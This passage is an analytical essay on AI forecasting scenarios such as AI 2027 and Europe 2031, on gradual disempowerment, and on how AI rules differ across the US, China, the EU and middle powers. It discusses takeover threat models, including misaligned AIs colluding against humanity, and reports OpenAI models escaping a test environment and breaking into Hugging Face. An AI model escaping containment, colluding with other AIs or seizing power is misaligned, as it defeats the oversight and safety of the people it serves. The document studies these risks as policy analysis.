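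Kokotajlo replied that power would be too concentrated by then for other countries' defences to matter. He expects that in 2028 the leading companies would buy up, join with or crush their competitors. The American projects merge in the slowdown ending, and he imagines they would in the race ending too, though the story doesn't describe it. Even if superintelligent hackers couldn't break into the French power grid, for example, he said France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

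He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he suspects that aligning it would delay the company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who commented on the post, was less worried about delays because defenders could tolerate being six months behind if an AI takeover required years of building physical infrastructure. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, warned that several misaligned AIs might work together against humanity and divide the gains. If he is right, having more developers in more countries helps only if some of them build AI they can trust.

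Kokotajlo's argument is strong for 2030, when Consensus-1 already runs the American and Chinese militaries. It is weaker for the two years before that, when other countries could still buy, copy or build better defences. *AI 2027* barely covers what they do in this period. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the story, and said he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep it simple and short. That pressure may explain some of the uniformity at the end.

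### Revised dates for *AI 2027*

According to a note now attached to *AI 2027*, its writers' median estimates already ranged from 2028 to 2035 when the story came out. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story, a figure they raised to 75% in July 2026.

Their forecasts moved earlier during 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers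 deliberately slow down. In the story, it arrives in September 2027.

The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI causes most of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. (The same team has also written a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China agree to what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a verified slowdown.)

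These revisions make the pace of *AI 2027* look more realistic than it did a year ago. But they concern frontier AI development, where a single date can apply to the whole world, so they don't show whether the scenario is right about individual countries. An American company could have automated researchers in 2027 whether or not anyone in Britain or India was allowed to use them.

### A scenario about Europe falling behind

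Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) begins with Europe's limited access to frontier AI models. A group of researchers published the scenario on 11 June 2026, and its early chapters cover real events. Anthropic had withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws, and the coalition formed to use the model for defence initially left Europe out. The US had also introduced a review of new frontier models that let it choose which partners would get them first. European governments could do little about this because Europe had only 5% of the world's AI compute, while the US had 80%.

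The fictional part runs from August 2026 to March 2031. At each step, something that affects many countries meets a condition particular to Europe:

| Year | Wider development | European condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | An open-source model gives criminals advanced hacking abilities | Some organisations have switched to weaker European AI | They lose access to their systems and pay ransoms |
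| 2029 | Demand for AI compute exceeds supply | Europe relies on American cloud companies | The US halves the compute available to most of Europe |
| 2030 | The US and China compete over robotics | Carmakers and toolmakers are in financial trouble | The leading American AI company buys them up |
| 2031 | Advanced AI chips depend on ASML's machines | ASML is Dutch, and Europe has little other leverage | Washington demands control of the company |

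In the 2027 step, criminals everywhere can download the same model, but the damage depends on each victim's defences. Germany and France have only just proposed a law requiring European AI for critical public services, but some organisations have already switched, leaving their defences well behind the frontier. A hospital that had kept an American supplier would have better tools against the same attackers.

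The attacks ease when the US and China both ban open-source frontier models. European organisations then have no powerful open model to use and become more dependent on closed American ones. So the widening gap between Europe and the US depends on the US and China adopting the same policy. If only the US banned such models, Europeans could still run Chinese ones, and the shortages of 2029 might hurt them less. But they would still need compute, and the cyberattacks might continue.

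In 2029, the US rations capacity by country, keeping most of it for itself and a few allies and putting most of Europe in a second tier. The EU considers retaliating with its strongest trade measures, but too few member states vote for them. European growth then falls well behind American growth for three reasons: Europe owns few of the companies that supply AI, its firms adopt AI more slowly, and they have limited access to the best models. The first two were true before the rationing, so ending it would close only part of the gap.

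After that, the divergence reinforces itself. Weak firms are cheap to buy, and once Americans own them, more of the profits from automation leave Europe. Unemployment and welfare costs rise while tax revenue falls. France runs into debt trouble first, followed by southern Europe. By 2031, Europe can become an American protectorate, side with China or try to manage alone.

Countries inside Europe diverge too, which few other scenarios show. In 2028 Washington forces the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its older chipmaking machines to China, and other EU members offer the Dutch little help. A single value for "Europe" would hide this conflict, which explains why the EU gets nothing in return for the concession.

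### How much of *Europe 2031* depends on its premises

Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, argues in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* that the plot relies on a chain of premises: AI matches the industrial revolution within years, nobody finds a cheap way to build frontier models, Europe's own models remain too far behind, Washington and Beijing ban open models, and the US is willing to use Europe's dependence against it.

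The scenario combines five premises, which makes it less likely than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, all five would hold only about 33% of the time. The premises aren't independent, since very powerful AI would make both bans and coercion more tempting. Europe could also lose a lot of ground if only three or four of them held. Still, the scenario follows one path, so readers can't see which premise matters most.

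Rationing requires demand for compute to outgrow supply. If businesses find fewer profitable uses for AI than developers hope, or if new models need much less compute for the same work, American cloud companies will have spare capacity and will want European customers. On the second possibility, the scenario holds that efficiency adds to the value of compute instead of replacing it, since developers with more chips also find more efficient methods. That is plausible for frontier developers, but less convincing for a hospital or an insurer for which a good model is enough.

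The scenario has some support. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues fit its assumption of fast progress. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that within days of the scenario's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its most advanced models, a step the story had placed in 2029. The order shows that Washington is willing to cut off access, but whether Europe's economy would decline as a result also depends on how long restrictions last and how good the alternatives are.

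The remedy is also disputed. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe try to make itself too important to cut off by building tens of gigawatts of data centres, partly with American companies, under European jurisdiction and with guaranteed access to frontier AI. In the story, Europe's shortfall against the US grows from about 16 gigawatts to over 200, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*.

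But American partners would remain subject to American law. The European Commission warns that the "sovereign" cloud services US companies already sell in Europe leave customers exposed to foreign laws and possible disruption, in a proposal quoted in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. In the scenario, the US government decides in 2029 how much compute American cloud companies may supply to Europe, so a guarantee from one of those companies would offer little protection if Washington overruled it.

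Data centres on European soil would still be better than distant ones. The US couldn't easily take them away, and Europeans could use them to run European models or any open ones that remained legal. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* suggests that nobody would lightly restrict a continent with half the world's compute. But Europe has a twentieth, and would be vulnerable for years while it built more.

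Another critic, in *Europe 2031: A Response, and Call for Open-Ended Inquiry*, accepts that policy advice involves value judgements but objects to hiding them inside a captivating story. One such judgement is how much Europe should give up for growth. The scenario's recommendations include making labour markets more flexible and accepting "ugly trade-offs". Someone who has just read several chapters about the EU's collapse may agree to these more readily than someone who sees the benefits and drawbacks side by side.

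### What the two viewpoints leave out

*AI 2027* describes compute, rules and models separately for the US and China, but uses the US to represent the rest of the world on work and public opinion, and ends with the same outcome everywhere. *Europe 2031* lets rules, access and growth vary by jurisdiction, but assumes a single level of frontier capability. Neither includes fragmentation as a separate scenario, since countries diverge throughout both stories.

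The American story barely covers how people elsewhere use AI or what their governments could do to affect the outcome. The European story covers some of this for Europe. Its summary presents other middle powers mainly as possible partners. Norway, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea might join a coalition because each has something to offer the AI industry. A system of country tiers would also have to assign Kenya and Brazil to a tier, and China might offer them compute or models if the US did not. The summary mentions Chinese credit only in Europe.

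Neither story explores slow progress, so a government can't learn from them which differences between countries would remain if AI improved only gradually after 2027. In Europe, slow adoption by firms would probably still reduce growth, but Washington would have much less reason to ration compute or seize ASML.

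## When is it reasonable to model one path for the world?

Modeling one path is enough when differences between countries wouldn't change which policy works best. This is often true of questions about what the best AI systems can do. It is less often true of questions about jobs, law and political control, because institutions make these outcomes differ between countries and an average across countries can hide serious harm.

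### What countries share

New AI capabilities spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as closed models from four to seven months earlier, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). In tests from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. A scenario for 2030 that gives criminals in every country much the same hacking tools may therefore be wrong by only a few months. Defences against those tools would still vary by country.

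Older capabilities also get cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance would take a sixty-fourth of the compute after four years, and better chips would cut the cost further. But competing at the frontier is getting more expensive, and training a single model is projected to cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027. A scenario writer can reasonably assume that much of the world will have the abilities of today's best models by 2030, but not that much of the world could build the best models of 2030.

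Countries also depend on the same chip supply chain. A long stoppage at ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the lithography machines used to make advanced chips, would delay those chips for buyers almost everywhere. A single worldwide value would describe that shock quite well, but it would describe export controls badly because they are meant to treat buyers differently. Even under export controls, some of the benefit of restricted chips reaches other countries. China can't easily buy the newest training chips, but its developers can download open-weight models that American companies trained on them, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out.

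Some catastrophes would also affect every country. An engineered pandemic would spread even to countries with good AI laws, and the misaligned AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* would reach them too. If the outcome is the same everywhere, a scenario doesn't need a separate ending for each country.

Adoption may also become more uniform. Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute over how fast very capable AI would spread through the economy. Sceptics point to labour opposition and political backlash, and argue that user numbers are a poor guide to deep economic change. Others reply that electricity transformed the economy even though it took decades to raise productivity measurably, and that future AI systems could overcome the obstacles to their own deployment. If AI can do that, a shortage of engineers or managers would hold a country back for less time than it did with earlier technologies,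 though a legal ban would be harder for AI to remove.

### The number of possible worlds

The practical argument for modeling one path is that people can absorb only a few scenarios. GO-Science, for example, started in 2023 with five axes of two values each, which combine into 32 possible worlds.

If each axis can have a different value in the US, China, the EU and the UK, each jurisdiction has 32 possible settings, and there are 32^4 = 1,048,576 possible worlds. The team could reduce this number by keeping two axes global, perhaps frontier capability and cooperation between governments, and letting the other three vary by jurisdiction. The global axes give 2^2 = 4 combinations and the local ones give 2^(3 × 4) = 4,096, so there are 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 worlds.

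That is a reduction of more than 98%, but an official who spent ten minutes on each world would still need over a year of full-time work to review them all. With only one local axis and two global ones, there would be 64 worlds.

These totals exaggerate the problem by counting every combination as equally worth considering. Britain is unlikely to have no access to American models if the whole EU has full access, for example, and a team could discard many other combinations in the same way. The number of combinations is a good reason to be selective about which variables differ by country, but not to keep them all the same, because a small set of scenarios can include one or two mixed-regime worlds.

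### Institutions that push countries apart

In August 2026, Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argued against assuming a single path. He says institutions affect what companies and governments have an incentive to do with AI, which rules they can enforce and what the public will accept. The US, China and the EU have long-standing and largely incompatible institutions, so he expects AI to spread through them at different speeds and in different ways.

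The EU's tradition of workers' rights and social security may help it absorb job losses with less conflict. The Chinese Communist Party can control both the deployment of AI and what people hear about it. Rules can also affect the models. Chinese law on generated content plausibly explains why some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, and Jedlička suggests that developers may pass such traits on to later models.

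He also thinks early decisions are hard to reverse, citing railways as an example. An Act of Parliament settled Britain's dispute over track width in 1846. The US had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. The example shows that politics can decide a technical question, but it is an odd choice for an argument about divergence, because the US settled on the same width as Britain. Early choices can also lock countries into the same path.

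Jedlička draws on comparative political economy, the study of why market economies differ. A standard work in the field, Hall and Soskice's *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (2001), places rich countries on a spectrum between two types. In a liberal market economy, such as the US or Britain, firms deal with workers, investors and suppliers mainly through competitive markets and formal contracts. In a coordinated market economy, such as Germany or Japan, firms rely more on long-term relationships, and often on employer associations and unions.

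Each type has its own strengths. An American firm can quickly hire people for a new product and dismiss them if it fails, which helps with radical innovation. German workers have more secure jobs and more specialised skills, so they are better placed to suggest small improvements to existing products. Hall and Soskice compared European patents in thirty classes of technology and found that the two countries had almost opposite specialisms. American firms specialised in fields such as biotechnology and semiconductors, while German firms specialised in areas like machine tools and transport.

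They predicted that, in response to the same shock from global competition, firms in liberal economies would press for deregulation, while many firms in coordinated economies would defend rules that benefited them. Changes in union membership broadly fit this prediction. Between the periods 1950–73 and 1985–92, average membership fell from 39% to 34% of workers in four liberal economies and rose from 49% to 57% in ten coordinated ones. But the coordinated economies varied widely, with membership rising from 71% to 95% in Sweden and falling from 34% to 25% in Japan.

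If the theory also holds for AI, an American insurer whose software could process most claims might dismiss half its claims staff, while a German one would be more likely to negotiate with its works council and reassign staff. If both insurers used the same model equally often, they would have the same adoption score but different scores for labour displacement.

The theory has limits as evidence about AI. Hall and Soskice concentrated on developed economies and described their approach as a work in progress. Later critics called it too static and argued that liberalisation had made the two types outdated. The theory also explains little about Kenya, where the shortage of skills and money may matter more than how firms coordinate. For such countries, absorptive capacity is a more useful idea. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) defines it as the ability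 to recognise, adapt and productively use AI.

### Is gradual disempowerment a single-path scenario?

Jedlička's main targets are scenarios in which people lose control over society slowly, without a sudden AI takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known one in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep some influence over the economy, culture and government both through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and because these systems need people to function. An employer has to offer conditions that workers will accept, and a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers can't ignore them entirely.

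As AI replaces human work and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken. A company that no longer needs staff can ignore their wishes and spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. Even if nobody builds a power-seeking AI, losses in one area cause losses in another until people can no longer reverse the process.

Jedlička objects that this assumes a fairly uniform rollout of AI that leads to "global and permanent" disempowerment whatever each country's history. It also leaves out most of the resistance he would expect. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Resistance could slow AI's spread in one country and fail in another. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality in this respect, because its race between the US and China shows AI developing at several speeds.

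Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition between states gives a reason to expect countries to act alike, so the charge that they simply assume one path for the world is only partly fair. If a government limits AI to protect its citizens' influence, its economy and army may fall behind those of a less careful rival, and it then has to follow that rival or accept a weaker position. They also expect different parts of society to slip out of human control at different rates.

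So the uniform ending is the conclusion of an argument about competition. Jedlička is right that the argument needs more detail about particular countries. For instance, it doesn't establish how large a disadvantage a careful country would suffer, or whether a large market like the EU could bear it for decades.

Jedlička's examples of divergence don't fully answer the argument either. Generous unemployment benefits would make job losses easier to bear, but workers no employer needs would still lose their bargaining power. The Chinese Communist Party's control over AI might protect the party's influence without protecting that of ordinary citizens. Countries with these institutions could still become disempowered, though in quite different ways. To show that some countries would avoid disempowerment, Jedlička would need examples of institutions that keep people in control even when the economy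 no longer depends on them. Successful resistance might create such institutions, though he acknowledges that he has no systematic procedure for turning his mechanisms into scenarios.

### How strongly competition pushes states together

There is historical evidence that competition affects many countries at once. In *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), Milner and Solstad studied the spread of twenty major technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, across nearly 160 countries and two centuries. They wanted to explain why many countries speed up their adoption of many technologies at the same time.

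Most countries get most of their technology from abroad, and industries that would lose from it usually lobby against it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments are more willing to overcome this opposition when they fear other states. Stalin made the connection openly in 1931, when he said the Soviet Union was 50 to 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten.

They found that adoption was faster when power was spread among more states than when it was concentrated. This partly supports Kulveit and colleagues, because rivalry between several strong states could speed up AI adoption even in countries whose voters and unions dislike it. But if one country got so far ahead that no other could challenge it, the same finding implies that all countries would face less pressure to adopt AI.

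The study also allows for many local differences. Milner and Solstad try to explain worldwide waves, and they state that they don't explain why some countries adopt faster than others. They cite earlier research that attributed about half of the observed variation in technology diffusion to lobbying. Countries that adopt a technology at the same speed can also use it under very different institutions. For example, the Soviet Union built steelworks and tractor factories like those in the US, but its workers didn't have the same rights as American workers.

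### A test for using one path

The history suggests a simple way to divide up a variable. Write the outcome in each place as a common part plus a local deviation:

local outcome = common part + local deviation

For AI adoption, the common part might be the world average, and a country's deviation is how far it is above or below that average. A scenario can safely use one path for a decision if ranking the available policies by the common part alone gives the same order as ranking them with any plausible set of deviations added. If a government will choose only one policy, only the top-ranked policy needs to stay the same.

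In an invented example, four places have adoption levels of 5, 4, 2 and 1, and a harm, perhaps a collapse in entry-level hiring, starts at level 4.

| Place | Adoption level | Deviation from average | Does the harm occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | Yes |
| B | 4 | +1 | Yes |
| C | 2 | −1 | No |
| D | 1 | −2 | No |
| World average | 3 | 0 | No |

The harm occurs in places A and B, but a scenario that uses the average shows none. Suppose the harm costs each affected place 10 units, and protection costs 3 units per place and prevents the harm completely. A planner who looks only at the average would protect nobody, and the world would lose 20 units. Protecting all four places would cost 12, and protecting only A and B would cost 6. Protecting nobody looks like the best option on the average but is the worst once the differences between places are included, so this scenario fails the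 test.

With a different threshold, the average would give the right policy for all four places. If the harm started at level 1, it would occur in every place and at the average, so protecting everyone would be right. If it started at level 6, nobody would need protection. Modeling one path is therefore reasonable when the differences between countries, whatever their size, don't put them on opposite sides of a point where the best policy changes.

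Without a threshold, an average can give the right answer for the world as a whole but the wrong one for some places. Suppose each level of adoption causes a loss of 2 units, and protection now costs 5 units per place. The average place loses 6, so protection is worthwhile for the four places together, which would pay 20 to avoid losing 24. But C loses only 4 and D only 2, so both would be better off without it. The average is therefore enough for an international body that has to choose a single policy for everyone, but not for the government of D.

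The test also limits how far the argument about cross-border catastrophes applies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three countries each have a 1% chance of causing a global pandemic in the next decade and a fourth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic is 12.7%. Assigning all four countries the average risk of 3.25% gives almost the same figure, 12.4%, so modeling one path is good enough for deciding how much to spend on vaccines.

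Modeling one path for the world is no use for deciding where to improve laboratory security. Everyone would suffer the same catastrophe, but most of the risk comes from the fourth country. Reducing that country's risk from 10% to 1% would cut the total to 3.9%, while eliminating the risk in the other three would leave the total at 10%.

Gradual disempowerment also fails the test, at least for now. Suppose a government must choose between passing a national law that reserves certain decisions for people and campaigning for an international agreement to do the same. If competition eventually forces every country that holds back to give in, the law only delays disempowerment, and the agreement should come first. If a country can hold back without falling too far behind, the law may be the better choice, because it doesn't need any other government's consent. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and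 colleagues have shown which of these is true. A set of scenarios about gradual disempowerment should therefore include one where the countries that hold back give in and another where they don't.

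## How far do AI rules differ between the US, China, the EU and others?

AI rules differ most in their legal force. The EU and China impose legal duties on AI developers, the US government mostly asks developers to cooperate, and many other governments publish voluntary guidance. The rules differ less in subject, since most governments that write them deal with risk assessment, testing, forbidden uses or accidents. The written laws illustrate Jedlička's claim that institutions push countries apart, but the claim is harder to show in practice because the EU has postponed some of its strictest duties and has only just begun to enforce others.

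### The EU has delayed some duties and added others

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of it regulates uses of AI. The European Commission's official guide, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The law classes other uses as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan.

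Under a separate part of the Act, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can argue otherwise.

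These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have it withdrawn, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

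The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force a week before those powers began. It delays the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, so a German employer that sorts job applications with AI doesn't have to meet them until then. For AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, the delay is a year, to 2 August 2028.

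The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The ban also affects general image generators, because providers must build in safeguards such as abuse detection before they sell a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

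### Washington and the American states disagree

The US Congress has not passed a general AI law. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that opposes creating a new federal AI regulator, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. In June, President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva.

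Some US states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, including some cases of model weight theft and loss of control. New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting incidents. Other state rules and proposals deal with discrimination in hiring and housing.

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy to replace the state laws. Executive Order 14365 asserts that federal policy takes priority, but according to the University of Turku study, it is uncertain whether the order would survive a constitutional challenge. A president can't override a state law alone. That requires an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law.

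The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will be able to block a bill that overrides state laws without replacing them with strong federal rules. Passing a strict law of their own would be harder, because Trump could veto it and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. A compromise is possible, since in June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a federal law that would regulate the most powerful systems. But until Congress and the president agree, a developer in San Francisco has duties under California law that federal law doesn't impose. A scenario with a single value for US rules can represent only one of these two levels of regulation.

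### China has binding rules but no general AI law

China had no national law devoted to AI as a whole in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law, along with rules on data, computing power and algorithms. The justice minister had made a similar promise earlier that year.

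Chinese regulators write rules for one kind of AI at a time. The Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services for the public. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. The provider is also responsible for what the service generates. Separate measures require two labels on AI-generated content, one that people can see and one that software can read. The 2023 measures don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, so they regulate launching a service more than training a model.

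China is also trying to shape international rules. On 6 November its legislature ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

### Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

South Korea's rules come closest to the EU's. Its AI Framework Act requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks, and it has a special category for the most powerful models. A model qualifies only if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it is state of the art, and it could have a severe impact.

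Britain has no general AI statute. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, its binding provisions on general-purpose AI are in two acts, on online safety and on crime, neither of which imposes duties on model developers. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit. Japan relies on guidance and on conditions for companies that sell AI to the government. India has voluntary guidelines and one binding set of rules, for online platforms and other intermediaries.

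### The same four questions everywhere

| | Before release | Who can stop a model | What firms must report | Who answers for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Document the model; above 10^25 operations, also test it and reduce large-scale risks | The AI Office | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The provider, through fines |
| US federal government | Nothing compulsory | No agency has a general power | No general duty | Nobody under a general AI law |
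| California | Publish a safety framework | No agency under Senate Bill 53 | Critical safety incidents | The developer, through civil penalties |
| China | For services that could sway opinion, assess security and file the algorithm | Regulators can suspend a service | Illegal content | The provider, as if it had produced the content itself |
| South Korea | Assess and manage risks | The science ministry can order a firm to end a breach | Nothing under the AI law | Developers and firms that deploy AI |
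| UK | Nothing compulsory | No AI regulator | No duty on model developers | Platforms and people who misuse AI |
| Japan | Nothing compulsory, except for government suppliers | No AI regulator | Incidents in government use | Suppliers, through their contracts |
| India | Nothing compulsory | No AI regulator | For platforms, certain crimes | Platforms, which lose legal protection |

The EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its provider has to test it and report serious incidents. The same model is below the compute thresholds in South Korea and California. China's rules depend mainly on whether the public can use the model.

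Only the EU and China have clear, general powers to take a model or an AI service off the market. The US government has no such general power, although in June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreigners' access to its most advanced models.

Reporting duties also cover different events. California's "critical safety incident" has no direct counterpart in the EU, and neither California's law nor the EU's requires developers to report near misses. A regulator that sees only the reports filed with it could therefore miss a problem that a foreign regulator already knows about.

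People harmed by AI get nothing when a regulator fines the company responsible, but they can sue it. The EU will make suing easier from 9 December 2026, when its revised product liability directive starts to treat software as a product. Injured people won't need to prove that the maker was careless. In the US, the White House framework tends to favour industry on developers' liability.

### What twenty middle powers have in common

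The middle-power study, published in August 2026, looked at the EU and nineteen jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Peru, Nigeria, Japan and Germany. Five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the results for each place. The researchers recorded rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating AI, banning and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, to distinguish countries without a rule from countries that nobody had checked.

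They found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three of the four areas, so governments have largely chosen the same subjects. But only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Half the jurisdictions have no binding national provisions, though the EU's apply in France and Germany.

Governments also disagree about which AI the rules cover. Of the seventeen jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI or something similar, fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content the AI produces. Only the EU and South Korea add a threshold for computing power. A company can check a threshold such as 10^26 operations more easily than a written description, which it may need a lawyer to interpret.

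Few jurisdictions legally require AI developers to test their models or report serious incidents. The study lists 136 provisions on evaluation. Six are binding, and two oblige the developer to test its model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The study's findings include the Korean duty, but its abstract omits it. Under 90 of the 136 provisions, organisations can check their own work. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU has a binding law that makes developers report serious incidents.

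Rules also reach companies by different routes. A quarter of the documents cover a single sector, such as banking or the courts, and about four in five of the responsible bodies existed before they took on AI. A bank supervisor can act quickly because it already has power over banks, but it has no power over anyone else. Existing rules also may not require anyone to report an AI failure that involves no fraud, data breach or outage.

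The sample isn't random, so the percentages don't describe the world as a whole. The researchers built their categories partly from EU law, which helps EU rules look complete. They counted sections of documents, so one important duty can count for less than several minor ones.

### Do governments agree about extreme risks?

There is some evidence that governments with very different political systems share the same worries about AI. The GCSP commentary finds four: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

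South Korea's decree, a Chinese standards framework and the bipartisan American draft all use a threshold near 10^26 operations. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release also has broad support. The EU requires it for the most capable models, the US is designing a voluntary scheme, and the Shanghai AI Lab has adopted its own testing framework.

However, these examples differ in legal force. A law, a draft bill and a laboratory's own policy can all address the same concern, but only the law is binding. The commentary also counts Brazil among the countries that have passed laws, although Brazil's general AI bill is still in committee and its existing binding rules cover courts, elections and crime. The commentary's proposed international threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 operations would exclude some models that the EU already treats as a systemic risk.

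The middle-power study gives a reason to doubt that shared worries have become shared rules. Among 127 prohibitions, the researchers found one about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none about the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They also found four different ways of forbidding a loss of control:

- The UAE's ethics principles say that AI must not autonomously hurt or deceive people.
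- New South Wales has guidance on kill switches and limits on self-replication.
- India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice tells developers when not to proceed.

No two of these share a threshold. The study left out defence and national security, where some of the missing rules may be. Even so, governments seem to agree much more about what could go wrong than about who has to prevent it. After a serious accident, that agreement about the dangers could make it easier to pass matching bans like those in the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario.

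### Enforcement and what developers actually do

The EU has the most detailed duties for model developers, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

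Member states are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for AI supervision, as 高 reported. National authorities will do much of the enforcing of the high-risk rules, so the same duty could be enforced more strictly in one member state than in another. The EU's institutions also disagree about how strict to be. During the negotiations over the July amendment, the Commission pressed for simpler rules while Parliament tried to keep strong protections. A single value for "EU rules" therefore describes the text of the law reasonably well but is a poor guide to its enforcement.

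Elsewhere, guidance that isn't legally binding can still change what companies do, so a comparison of binding laws alone would miss its effect. A Japanese expert told researchers studying middle powers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it.

Frontier developers also do some things that few laws require. They let outside organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release, though the testers complain of uneven access and often get days instead of weeks to run their tests. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, customers in countries without a testing law still benefit from the tests. Documentation can differ more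 between countries, since a company can give European customers all of it and others much less.

### Different rules and different trajectories

AI rules in the US, China and the EU are developing in different directions. The US is not just behind the EU, because the White House doesn't intend American policy to become a version of the AI Act. But an AI trajectory also includes capability, access, use and effects, and there is little evidence so far that AI rules have made these differ much between the three.

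One reason is that the Commission has had its powers over model providers for only four months, and the high-risk duties, which could change how European employers, schools and banks use AI, don't start until December 2027. So far, rules have changed what people can get from AI only in narrow ways. Some Chinese models refuse political questions, and a company can no longer lawfully sell a nudification app in the EU, even if the app is legal elsewhere.

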